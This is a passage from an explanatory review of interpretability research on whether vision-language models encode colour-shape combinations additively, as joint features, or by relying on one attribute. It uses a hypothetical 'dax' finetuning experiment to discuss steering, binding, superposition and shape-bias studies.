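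The evidence for shape is much weaker. Success in the shape test varied widely with the original shape. With averages, Qwen changed its answer in 86 per cent of attempts for stars and 1 per cent for squares. Savietto and colleagues suggest that colour belongs to an object's surface, whereas the shape of a natural object depends on context, and that their clean synthetic shapes are too unlike natural ones. They may be right, but the models may also store shape in a less reusable form than colour. Steering shape across colours in synthetic pictures would help to distinguish these explanations, and would be closer to the dax task than steering shape in photographs.

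Savietto and colleagues take the success of the pair averages in Qwen and Gemma to suggest that the models combine colour and shape by addition, but this result is hard to interpret. The average for red squares contains the interaction term for red squares, so replacing it with the average for blue triangles also changes the interaction term. The source and target also always differed in both attributes. A more direct test would build the vector for blue triangles from only the blue part and the triangle part, estimated without any pictures of blue triangles, and check whether it steers as well as the full average.

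The results for the vectors with fewer dimensions come closer to such a test. Removing everything outside the ten main dimensions raised success with pairs from 0 to 44.2 per cent in Qwen and from 2.0 to 46.8 per cent in InternVL, so whatever the models respond to seems to lie largely within a space that an additive code could fill. However, this step may have removed quirks of the classifiers rather than anything specific to pairs in the model. It also lowered Qwen's success from 53.5 to 37.8 per cent with a simpler classifier that averaged all the tokens of a picture.

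### Overlapping vectors and wrong answers

If colour and shape have separate features, the vectors for red squares and red circles overlap because they share a part for red, and a model may mistake one for the other. Pair-specific features would avoid this problem. Savietto and colleagues tested for such mistakes with pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and questions such as whether the picture contained a purple heart. For each picture, they found the object whose vector was most similar to the target's, grouped the pictures by that similarity and computed the accuracy in each group.

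Accuracy fell as the similarity rose. When the target was present, the correlation was −0.90 for Qwen and InternVL and −0.97 for Gemma, because the models overlooked the target among similar objects. When it was absent, the correlation was −0.83 for Qwen, −0.88 for InternVL and −0.69 for Gemma, because the models reported an object that was not there. The vectors came from pictures of single shapes, so they contained no information about the crowded scenes.

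The correlations are a little less impressive than they sound because they relate group averages, which removes most of the scatter among individual pictures. Also, similarity mainly reflects whether two objects share an attribute, so counting shared attributes might predict the errors about as well. The result still favours a code with shared parts, because a local code would not explain why a purple heart is harder to distinguish from a purple star than from a green star.

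In a second task, the models chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a given colour. The overlap between colour vectors correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on a standard colour wheel. The two measures predicted the models' answers about equally well, at roughly 70 to 75 per cent. The overlap between colour vectors seems to matter for how the models judge colours, but this task did not test how they combine colour with shape.

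### Small interaction terms and new labels

The main objection to the view is that none of this evidence measures what matters for the dax experiment, because an additive approximation can be excellent on average and still leave out the part that determines the answer. In a constructed example, the colour part and the shape part each have length 10, the interaction term has length 1, and all three are at right angles. The interaction term then accounts for 1/201 of the variation among the cell averages, or about 0.5 per cent, so a researcher could correctly report that the code is 99.5 per cent additive. But if individual pictures vary around their cell average with a standard deviation of 0.25 along the interaction direction, a linear readout can use that direction to apply the XOR rule almost without error.

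In 2024, Trager and colleagues proved that, at the last layer, the log-odds between two outputs, here "dax" and "wug", split into separate contributions from the attributes exactly when the interaction term is at right angles to the difference between the two output vectors. Even a large interaction term then has no effect on the choice, whereas a small one that lies along this difference may decide it. The result doesn't extend to earlier layers, where the non-linear steps that follow can amplify a small difference.

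The models in these studies also had not learned a new category. This matters less if the vision encoder and projector stay frozen during finetuning, because the geometry that Savietto and colleagues measured does not change. But any new feature would then have to form in the language model, whose layers they did not examine.

Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, finetuned their models on pictures of rendered objects in eight colours and four shapes. They withheld some combinations from training, including red cubes, but kept red objects of other shapes and cubes of other colours. The models then had to choose the right label for a single object from all the combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the validation and test sets, which each contain withheld combinations, and on new pictures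 of the trained combinations.

| Model | Trained combinations, after finetuning | Withheld (validation), before → after | Withheld (test), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6 | 67.8 → 93.6 | 87.4 → 91.2 |
| ViLT | 94.7 | 34.5 → 63.5 | 44.9 → 77.2 |
| Diffusion Classifier | 97.2 | 58.0 → 99.5 | 60.0 → 99.5 |

ViLT is another image-and-text model, and Diffusion Classifier uses an image generator to choose between labels. CLIP, ViLT and Diffusion Classifier all improved on combinations unseen in finetuning, as expected if finetuning had sharpened separate colour and shape features. However, CLIP's gain on the test set was smaller than the variation between its training runs. ViLT still scored much lower on these combinations than on trained ones, and often got one attribute right and the other wrong, calling a cyan cone blue or a grey cylinder a cube. Finetuning may therefore have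 left ViLT with features that work less well on pairs it was not trained on.

The labels in this study were ordinary words for colours and shapes. A model can get "red cube" right by naming the colour and then the shape, without combining them. Under the AND rule, "dax" is a single word for a colour and a shape together, so learning it could strengthen the model's combination of the two.

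## The view that the model forms a feature for the combination

On the rival view, a model that learns "dax" develops a direction in its activations specifically for red cubes, which later layers can use without combining colour and shape again. Networks can form such a feature, but it is less clear why training would produce one when adding the colour and shape signals and applying a cut-off is enough for the AND rule.

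### What a category node saves

One reason comes from *Neural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay about how to design a network. Yudkowsky imagines two kinds of objects arriving on a conveyor belt. The typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. The typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium. The task is to predict an object's unknown properties, such as the metal inside, from the known ones.

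His first network links every property directly to every other and has no unit for "blegg". Activation passes back and forth between the properties until it settles. The second network has a central node for the category. Known properties activate this node, which then activates the unknown ones. For N properties, the first network needs N(N − 1)/2 links and the second needs N, so with 20 properties the first needs 190 links and the second needs 20. The second network also produces a result in one pass and avoids double counting, in which a suspected glow raises the estimate for vanadium, which then raises the estimate for the glow.

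The number of links that a feature for red cubes saves depends on how many answers the model must learn about them. In the toy task it learns only the word "dax". Suppose finetuning also taught the model that daxes are heavy, magnetic and hollow. Without the joint feature, each answer needs one link from red and one from cube, so k answers need 2k links. With the joint feature, two links lead into it and one leads out to each answer, so k answers need k + 2 links. The joint feature therefore needs more links for one answer (three against two) but fewer for ten (12 against 20). A researcher could test this by finetuning one copy of a model on the word alone and another on the word plus nine further facts about daxes, then comparing their interaction terms.

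This argument is about design and isn't evidence about trained models. A reader later commented that the essay's assumptions about networks were out of date, because successful networks since 2015 have tended to change the data only slightly at each layer and don't look like tidy logical circuits. The number of links also matters less in a transformer, where each unit in a layer typically has a weight for every number in the activation, whether or not the model needs it. The central node also isn't strictly a conjunction, because it adds up evidence and can therefore be activated by an object that lacks one typical property.

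The essay gives a better case for joint features in an aside. Suppose a sea-blue colour alone suggests vanadium, and so does a spheroid shape alone, but the two together always mean palladium. Neither of Yudkowsky's networks can easily represent this without extra nodes. A sum of a colour part and a shape part cannot represent it either, because two parts that each raise the estimate for vanadium cannot lower it together.

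### Two objects in one picture

A picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere and a picture of a blue cube beside a red sphere both contain red, blue, a cube and a sphere. A model that stored only an unordered list of these features would have the same list for both pictures and could not tell that only the first contains a dax.

Keeping track of which features belong to the same object is known as the binding problem. It arises for additive codes as soon as a model adds up the vectors of several objects:

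(red + cube) + (blue + sphere) = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* with a duck and a capybara. A plain sum represents that both animals are in the scene, but not which is sitting on the other. The table shows three remedies.

| What the model stores | Red cube left, blue sphere right | Blue cube left, red sphere right |
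|---|---|---|
| Unordered list | red, blue, cube, sphere | red, blue, cube, sphere |
| Joint features | red-cube, blue-sphere | blue-cube, red-sphere |
| Separate features by location | left: red, cube; right: blue, sphere | left: blue, cube; right: red, sphere |
| Separate features with tags | red-1, cube-1, blue-2, sphere-2 | blue-1, cube-1, red-2, sphere-2 |

Joint features solve the problem directly, at the price of a feature for every pair.

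A vision-language model needs almost no extra machinery to store information by location, because the vision encoder produces a separate vector for each patch of the image. A single vector can also hold information about several locations. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme in which the vector for a pair of objects is Ax + By, where x and y are the objects' vectors and A and B are fixed matrices. If the matrices are random rotations, "red on the left" and "red on the right" become nearly perpendicular directions, and a later layer can read them separately.

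A tag is an arbitrary label, such as "1", that the model attaches to all the features of one object. A later layer only has to check whether red and cube have the same tag.

Only the first remedy supports the view that the model forms a feature for the combination. The toy task described so far doesn't raise the binding problem, because each picture shows one object. To test binding, the researcher has to ask whether a picture with several objects contains a dax. The critical case is then a red sphere beside a blue cube, because the picture contains both red and a cube but no dax.

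### Where image encoders keep the pairing

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information an image encoder retains about which colours go with which shapes. Each picture contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, chosen so that knowing which colours and shapes were present helped very little in identifying the objects. They trained classifiers to identify the objects from the final activations of the encoder DINOv2-Large. They then took the uncertainty that remained about the objects once the colours and shapes were known, and computed how much of it each classifier removed.

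They examined two parts of the encoder's output: a single summary token for the whole image, and the full set of patch vectors.

| Activations | Classifier | Share of the pairing information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 42.4% |
| Patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

The linear classifier is the one that would find a direction for red squares, and it found very little. The 0.8 per cent figure is somewhat harsh, because Huang and colleagues subtracted all the colour and shape information that a quadratic classifier can read. Subtracting only what a linear classifier can read gives about 9 per cent, which is still small.

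A quadratic classifier can multiply the activation's numbers together. Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted version with one matrix for each colour and one for each shape. It scored a red square by the dot product of what the red and square matrices extracted, and it lost only 2.4 bits, out of 39.9 bits of total uncertainty about the objects. They call this a "conjunctive encoding", but it need not involve joint features. If the red matrix extracts a list of the places that contain something red, and the square matrix extracts a list of the places that contain a square, their dot product counts the places on both lists. Separate colour and shape features that share a location or a tag would therefore produce the same result.

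The patch vectors retained nearly all the pairing information. When an object was present, the classifier almost always put its largest weight on that object's own patch, as expected if the encoder stores features by location. Since the classifier's last step was quadratic, the result doesn't show whether the patch also has a direction for the pair. Vision-language models generally pass the patch vectors to the language model, so most of the pairing information should be available to it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the language model uses that information.

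### How vision-language models bind

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, compared the two codes directly in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They showed the model single letters in four colours and four shapes, and calculated how similar its activations were for each pair of coloured letters. They then correlated these similarities with two templates. In the compositional template, objects that share one attribute have an intermediate similarity, while in the conjunctive template, every colour-shape pair has its own unrelated representation.

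The correlations were 0.93 with the compositional template and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The two templates resemble each other, since both give every object a similarity of 1 with itself, so the 0.63 is not necessarily partial support for joint features. The first three rows of the next table come from a constructed calculation that assumes template values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and colour and shape parts of equal size.

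| Code | Correlation with compositional template | Correlation with conjunctive template |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Equal mix (the average of the two templates) | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Local (one unit per pair) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, as measured | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Even an additive code would score 0.63 on the conjunctive template, so the model's shortfall on the compositional template probably has another cause, such as some letters looking more alike than others. This agrees with the pattern Savietto and colleagues found for coloured shapes, and it is evidence against joint features in a model that has not yet learned any new categories.

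Haputhanthri and colleagues also finetuned all the model's weights to detect whether a picture of 50 objects contained a target such as a blue H. The distractors shared the target's colour or its shape. Six colour-letter pairs served as targets in training, and ten others in the tests. One version of the model answered directly, while another first listed the position, shape and colour of the objects one by one.

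Both versions were almost perfect when the picture contained one target. With more copies of the target, the version that listed objects still did well, but the direct version did not. This is surprising if direct training had produced a detector for a combination such as blue H, because extra blue Hs should make the detector respond more strongly. The direct version seems to have learned some pattern found in pictures with exactly one target. But the target named in the prompt changed from picture to picture, so a detector for any one combination would have been of limited use. The dax task uses the same combination throughout, so a joint feature is more likely to form.

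Other work suggests that models use tags. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, report that vision-language models bind features through spatial indices that are independent of content, and trace binding errors to failures of this mechanism. Such an index acts as a tag based on an object's location, so the same index could link red to cube in one picture and blue to sphere in the next.

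A model's way of binding can change with training. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on texts that listed coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle"), matched each shape with an item, and ended with the question of which item went with red. To answer, the model had to link red to the circle and the circle to its item. Its answers were all correct with up to eight objects, the most it had seen in training, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 per cent on longer lists. They then trained it on pictures of the coloured shapes, and finally on a mixture of pictures and text. Accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5 per cent, although the model had still never trained on more than eight objects.

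To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues copied activations between pairs of inputs for which relying on position would give one answer and relying on content another. Before pictures were introduced, the model's last layer relied almost entirely on position, such as "the item for the second object". Afterwards it mostly matched content, which they call symbolic binding. They argue that this happened because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so a shortcut based on order stops working. Longer inputs account for only part of the gain, since padding the text with meaningless tokens raised accuracy to 57.5 per cent without any pictures.

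The same shift is smaller in the large models. The ratio of symbolic to positional binding was 1.82 in the text model Qwen3 and 2.46 in its vision-language counterpart. In the two preceding generations, the ratio rose by about 0.1 or less.

This makes it plausible that finetuning on daxes could change how a model combines colour and shape, but it doesn't favour joint features, because symbolic binding matches separate representations of "red" and "circle". Buzeta and colleagues also measured this binding on text, where the two words are already separate tokens.

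### Many combinations from few units

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an informal post, argues that a network does not need a unit for each combination. This answers a standard objection to joint features, which is that there would be too many of them. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes make 10,000 pairs, even without textures and sizes. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove the post's core result in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*.

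Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. It works when only a few features are present at a time. The question in the post is how many neurons a single layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features, so that a weighted sum of the neurons can recover each AND with an error below some small ε. The obvious solution has one neuron per pair, like the red + cube − 1 unit from the XOR example. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

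In the solution that uses fewer neurons, each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it outputs something only when at least two of its features are present. No single neuron represents red cubes, so a later layer detects a red cube by averaging all the neurons whose selections include both red and cube.

Suppose there are ten such neurons, and one of them also includes "large". A large red cube makes nine neurons output 1 and the tenth output 2, for an average of 1.1 instead of the correct 1. A large red sphere makes nine output 0 and the tenth output 1, for an average of 0.1 instead of the correct 0. The error shrinks as the number of neurons grows. If many features were present at once, most neurons would fire because of features other than red and cube, and the averages would be useless.

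Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only as the eighth power of the logarithm of m, or roughly as the square root of m if the input features are themselves in superposition. With an error of 0.1 and an unstated constant set to 1, the first formula gives about 500 million neurons for 1,000 features, a thousand times as many as the obvious solution. It gives fewer neurons than the obvious solution only above several hundred thousand features. Proofs of this kind are often loose, and according to the post, real networks probably use messier and more efficient versions.

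The savings are also limited. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to m′ log m′, where m′ is the number of outputs. Hänni and colleagues count the neurons that compute the ANDs, but not the weights that later layers need to read each one. The model may need few parameters for combinations it never uses, but it still needs weights for those it does use.

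The result weakens the objection about numbers, but it does not show that finetuned models store pairs in this way. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains a readable direction for every AND. They warn that a classifier may therefore find a combination that the network never uses, which makes the view harder to confirm. This is another reason to check the untuned model for a red-cube direction.

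### Monkeys and models trained for reward

Some evidence suggests that training for correct answers alone favours combinations. In a poster abstract for the Vision Sciences Society, *State-space modeling reveals separable cognitive color and shape representations in macaques*, Loggia and Conway (2026) compared the choices of four macaques with those of models. Over four years, the monkeys played a touchscreen game that showed four objects at a time. The 1,296 objects in the set varied in colour and in two dimensions of shape, and every shape came in every colour. The reward for touching an object depended on its colour-shape combination and varied smoothly across combinations.

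A category-learning model fitted the monkeys' choices better than a model based on memorising individual pairs (average negative log-likelihood 0.43 against 0.58; lower is better). The categories depended mainly on shape at first and gradually came to depend on colour too. Once learning had levelled off, the covariance between colour and shape in these categories averaged 0.08. Loggia and Conway also trained models to maximise reward, without fitting them to the monkeys' behaviour. In those models the covariance averaged 0.34, and Loggia and Conway describe the categories as conjunctive.

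Finetuning resembles the training of the reward-only models, since it adjusts the weights only to make the correct word more probable. The comparison is suggestive, but the reward-only models were not vision-language models, and their reward depended on combinations in a way that the AND rule does not. A low covariance also doesn't imply an additive code. For example, a category centred on red cubes has zero covariance if its tolerance for other colours doesn't depend on shape, yet it still responds only to a combination.

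### More than a cut-off on a sum

Both views could account for the unit that outputs red + cube − 1 when this is positive, which shows why the two are hard to tell apart. The unit only applies a cut-off to a sum, but its output has an interaction term, so it counts as a joint feature under the definition used so far.

A minimum requirement is that the cut-off belongs to the network and not to the researcher's classifier.

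A stricter requirement is that having one attribute cannot make up for lacking the other. The constructed table compares the unit above with one that multiplies the two scores.

| Object | Red score | Cube score | Sum minus 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vivid red cube with rounded corners | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Extremely vivid red sphere | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

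The two units would respond alike to ordinary red cubes, red spheres, blue cubes and blue spheres, but differently when one attribute is unusually strong. A researcher could make red spheres more saturated, or make them fill more of the picture, and check whether the candidate feature starts to respond. If it does, strong colour can still make up for the wrong shape.

A joint feature should also have uses beyond producing the word. A unit that adds together its signals for red and cube just before the model answers "dax" may only be a step in producing that answer. A feature for red cubes should still respond when the researcher asks a different question about the same picture, or retrains the model to call red cubes "wugs". It should also help the model learn further facts about red cubes, which is what would make a category node efficient.

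A further test uses pictures with several objects. A cut-off on pooled scores cannot distinguish a red sphere beside a blue cube from a red cube beside a blue sphere, because both pictures get one point for red and one for cube. A candidate feature that responds equally to both detects that the two attributes are present, but not whether they belong to the same object. If it responds only to the picture with the red cube, the model has bound colour to shape, but it may have done so by adding the scores within each patch. The researcher then has to repeat the test with vivid colours on the activation of a single patch.

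## The view that the model relies on one attribute

On a third view, finetuning makes the model rely on whichever attribute is easier for it to use, and the other has little influence on the label. The two views so far assume that the model's answer depends on both colour and shape. However, when the training pictures show only red cubes labelled "dax" and blue spheres labelled "wug", either attribute alone is enough to tell the labels apart.

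The main argument for this view is that training changes the weights only while the model's predictions are wrong or uncertain. Once the model can reliably separate daxes from wugs by colour with high confidence, its errors are too small for it to learn much about shape. The view doesn't apply to the AND and XOR rules, which no single attribute can satisfy.

### Scores for the two missing combinations

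Scoring red spheres and blue cubes with the finetuned model tests this view. Suppose the model's score for "dax" (the log-odds of "dax" over "wug") is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Red adds a and blue subtracts a, while a cube adds b and a sphere subtracts b. The table compares some possible models, all chosen to give the training pictures the same scores.

| Model | Red cube | Blue sphere | Red sphere | Blue cube |
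|---|---|---|---|---|
| General formula | a + b | −a − b | a − b | b − a |
| Colour only (a = 4, b = 0) | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Mostly colour (a = 3, b = 1) | 4 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Both equally (a = b = 2) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| A red-cube detector (+4) and a blue-sphere detector (−4) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| A red-cube detector only (+8, starting from −4) | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The test identifies a model that relies on colour. It also identifies a model with a single red-cube detector, because that model calls both new objects wugs. But a model that uses colour and shape equally gets the same four scores as a model with two pair detectors, so the test can't distinguish equal use of both attributes from joint features.

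The researcher should record the scores as well as the chosen words. With a = 2.1 and b = 1.9, a red sphere scores 0.2, which corresponds to a 55 per cent probability of "dax". A model that always picks the more probable word would follow colour every time, just as a model that ignores shape would. Half the difference between the red-sphere and blue-cube scores equals a − b, and taking the difference cancels any general preference for one of the two words.

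Testing a red cone helps somewhat with the ambiguous case. If cones count towards neither label, a red cone scores 2 in the model that uses both attributes equally and 0 with strict pair detectors. The model might respond to cones more as it does to cubes than to spheres, so the researcher should also test blue cones. Half the difference between the scores for red and blue cones is a, whatever the cone shape contributes. Half the difference between the scores for green cubes and green spheres is b. In an additive model the two estimates add up to the red cube's score of 4, while for strict pair detectors both are zero.

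A pair detector may also respond to similar objects. Suppose each detector responds at half strength to an object that shares one attribute with its target. A red cone then scores 2, and a red sphere scores 2 − 2 = 0, just as in the additive model. The scores for these objects therefore can't distinguish the two models, so the researcher has to look at the activations.

### Preferring an attribute and following a rule

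Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, use "dax" and "fep" to illustrate a closely related problem. They separate a learner's preference for one attribute from how it generalises. A rule-based learner uses as few attributes as the examples require, while an exemplar-based learner compares every attribute of a new object with those of the objects it has seen.

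The test with two opposite cells, which they call cue conflict, measures only the preference. A rule-based learner could choose either attribute, and an exemplar-based learner finds that a red sphere has one attribute in common with each category. To tell the learners apart, they added two other training conditions. In terms of the toy task, with red spheres as the test object and colour as the intended rule, the conditions are:

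| Condition | Training pictures | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red cube dax, blue sphere wug | Depends on preferred attribute | Undecided |
| Zero shot | Red cube dax, blue cube wug | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Red cube dax, blue sphere wug, blue cube wug | Dax | Undecided |

The blue cube in the partial-exposure condition shows that being a cube isn't enough to make something a dax, so a rule-based learner switches to colour. The blue cube doesn't help an exemplar-based learner, because it shares neither attribute with a red sphere. Dasgupta and her co-authors measure exemplar bias by how much accuracy falls from the zero-shot condition to partial exposure.

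They trained a small network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the competing attribute. On reviews with the combination of attributes left out of training, its accuracy was 84 per cent in the zero-shot condition, 19.7 per cent under cue conflict and 30.1 per cent with partial exposure. Under cue conflict, it therefore classified these reviews by the word "film" about four times in five, and adding reviews that contradicted this shortcut helped only a little. Image networks trained on photographs of celebrities also tended to do worse with partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition, even when the attributes were equally easy to learn.

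These results support only part of the view. The networks relied more on some attributes than on others, but the unnecessary attribute also affected their answers. A fall in accuracy after partial exposure could mean that a network compares objects by similarity, or that it has learned the conjunctive category "red and a cube", which fits all three training cells but excludes a red sphere.

### Why the easier attribute tends to dominate

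A simple calculation shows how a modest difference between attributes can become a large difference in reliance. Suppose a linear readout starts with zero weights. Colour produces a signal of size u in the activation and shape produces one of size v, at right angles to it. In every training picture the two signals point towards the same label, so each update raises the colour weight in proportion to u and the shape weight in proportion to v. To produce the score, the readout multiplies each weight by its signal again, so that

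a : b = u² : v²

If the colour signal is twice as large as the shape signal, colour contributes four times as much as shape to the score. When the training pictures reach scores of 4 and −4, the colour contribution a is 3.2 and the shape contribution b is 0.8. A red sphere then scores 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, which corresponds to a 92 per cent probability of "dax". Training several layers at once can widen the gap, because changes in one layer strengthen the signal that the next layer learns from.

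Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar pattern in image networks trained from scratch. Their pictures combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A linear classifier could read colour most accurately from the untrained networks' upper layers, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on pictures in which two attributes each predicted the label perfectly. When those attributes were colour and shape, the classifier could read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. When the attributes were shape and texture, the classifier read shape more accurately than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50.

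They also tested whether a network would rely on an easier feature when a harder one was more predictive. Its input was a string of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained one that requires an XOR computation. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature predicted the label only 80 per cent of the time and the XOR feature predicted it 90 per cent of the time.

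With two opposite cells, a combination of colour and shape is harder to compute than either attribute alone and no more accurate, so this result favours reliance on one attribute. It is weaker evidence about the AND rule, for which adding the two attributes is enough.

Which attributes are easy for a network may also depend on its earlier training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which uses similar sets of colours, textures and shapes, lists learning order among the influences on what a network represents. A vision-language model has already learned a lot about colours and shapes before it is finetuned on daxes, so the order of difficulty found in networks trained from scratch may not apply.

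### Thirty-seven features in a language model

An informal 2026 study applied the same two-by-two design to text, using a finetuned language model. In one case, the researcher trained Qwen3-1.7B to give one label to passages of Spanish code and another to English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model labelled the test passages by language, not by whether they were code.

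The study covered 37 features, including emotional tone, lying and writing in capitals. These gave 663 usable pairs, and the researcher trained on both ways of pairing the values, for a total of 1,326 contests. The result of each contest was the average lead, in log-odds, of one feature over the other in the two held-out cells, which is a − b for the dax task.

The researcher then gave every feature a single strength, like a chess rating, and predicted each lead from the difference between two strengths. Strengths calculated without a given pair predicted that pair's winner in 92.4 per cent of cases and explained 74 per cent of the variation in the leads. The feature a model follows therefore seems to depend mostly on the two features themselves, as expected under this view. However, a large lead doesn't show that the losing feature had no influence, because a lead of 6 could come from values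 of 6 and 0 or of 10 and 4.

The same contests produced a different ranking with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, here without changing the model. Strengths predicted the winner even more reliably among probes, in 96.5 per cent of pairs. A probe's preference closely followed how much each feature changed the average activation over the passage, as we would expect from the calculation with u² and v². But the rankings for finetuning and probing had a correlation of only 0.63. The size of the activation difference at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, was a better guide to finetuning, with a correlation of 0.85.

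Probes of the visual tokens may therefore not reliably predict whether a model will learn "dax" as a colour or a shape. Even if the colour signal there is larger, finetuning may not favour colour.

Some of the other results suggest changes to the design of a dax experiment:

- **Instructions.** Telling the model which feature to use usually moved the finetuned model towards that feature but barely affected the probe. A question such as "Judging by shape, is this a dax?" could change what the model learns.
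- **Pairing.** Trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the model learned mood. When the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. A second dax experiment should train on red spheres and blue cubes.
- **Close contests.** About 40 per cent of finetuning runs with nearly equal features ended with the model giving the same label to almost everything. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model followed. These cases need several training runs.
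- **A third cell.** Adding one of the missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, gave correct answers on the fourth in 69 per cent of pairs. It generally failed when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 in log-odds.

The study is exploratory. An AI system ran most of the experiments, and the researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80 per cent chance of being right. The ranking of features carried over fairly well to four other language models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for finetuning. None of the models processed images, so the results don't show whether colour or shape is the stronger feature.

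### Shape against colour in vision-language models

*The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) compared colour and shape directly in Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model. It used three tasks and photographs of toy objects in ten shapes and four colours.

| Task | What the model sees | Choice by shape | Choice by colour |
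|---|---|---|---|
| One category | Three green cubes with the same nonsense name | Extends the name to a yellow cube | Extends the name to a green sphere |
| Two categories | A green cube called "dax" and a yellow sphere called "fep" | Calls a yellow cube a dax | Calls a green sphere a dax |
| Odd one out | Green cubes, one green cylinder and one yellow cube | Picks the cylinder | Picks the yellow cube |

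The two-category task is the test with opposite cells. The models learned the names from examples in the prompt, so their weights didn't change. Overall, they had a moderate preference for shape, the opposite of what Hermann and Lampinen found in networks trained from scratch. Tür and colleagues found a similar preference for shape over texture.

Allen and her co-authors found that the preference also depended on whether the objects were presented as photographs or as descriptions such as "a red cube". The difference was statistically significant for all three models, with t-values of 12.5, 2.4 and 8.8, and explained about 16, 0.7 and 9 per cent of the variance that remained after accounting for the task. Photographs usually strengthened the preference for shape, but in the odd-one-out task they weakened it for Claude and, less clearly, for GPT-4o.

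In written descriptions, models favoured the attribute that came first. This order effect had t-values of 6.3, 12.1 and 9.2 and explained about 2, 15 and 9 per cent of the variance. The objects were the same whichever word came first, so a fixed ranking of colour and shape can't explain the models' choices. A caption or question that mentions colour before shape could bias a dax experiment in the same way.

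Allen and colleagues used a summary score, the share of choices by shape minus the share by colour. This score is zero both for a model that extends the name to both kinds of new object and for one that extends it to neither. In the one-category task with written descriptions, GPT-4o and Claude extended the name to neither, as would a model that had taken it to mean "green and a cube". Separate scores for the two objects would distinguish these cases.

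These models' preference for shape makes it more likely that finetuning on red cubes and blue spheres would produce a model that relies on shape. But the evidence is indirect. Allen and her co-authors cite earlier work showing that models generalise differently from examples in the prompt than from information stored in their weights. All three models also now have successors.

### Shape against texture

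There is more evidence on shape and texture. A standard set of test pictures gives an object of one category the texture of another, such as an elephant's outline filled with the texture of bottles. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A model that gives 30 shape answers and 20 texture answers to 1,000 pictures has a shape bias of 60 per cent, the same as a model that gives 600 and 400.

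Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured this bias on 1,200 such pictures.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| Vision-language models, answering questions | 52.9–73.8% |
| CLIP image encoder | about 60% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |

A model with a shape bias of 60 per cent may follow shape on six pictures out of ten and texture on the other four, rather than balancing both attributes on each picture. In the three models that allowed this analysis, the probabilities of the shape and texture answers for individual pictures were usually close to either 0 or 100 per cent.

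Probabilities exaggerate the contrast, because a lead of only 5 in log-odds gives the leading answer a probability of more than 99 per cent. The second-ranked answers are better evidence. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable answers in only 17.7 per cent of cases. If texture had nearly matched shape, it should have come second more often.

In a dax experiment, scores for many red spheres could average zero even if some pictures had large positive scores and others had large negative ones. The researcher therefore needs the distribution of scores to distinguish a model that switches between attributes from one picture to the next from one that gives them equal weight in each picture.

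*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises the test pictures because their "texture" also contains colour and parts of the original object's outline, and because a choice between shape and texture leaves out colour. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the texture also contains shape information. Plain rendered cubes and spheres largely avoid this problem.

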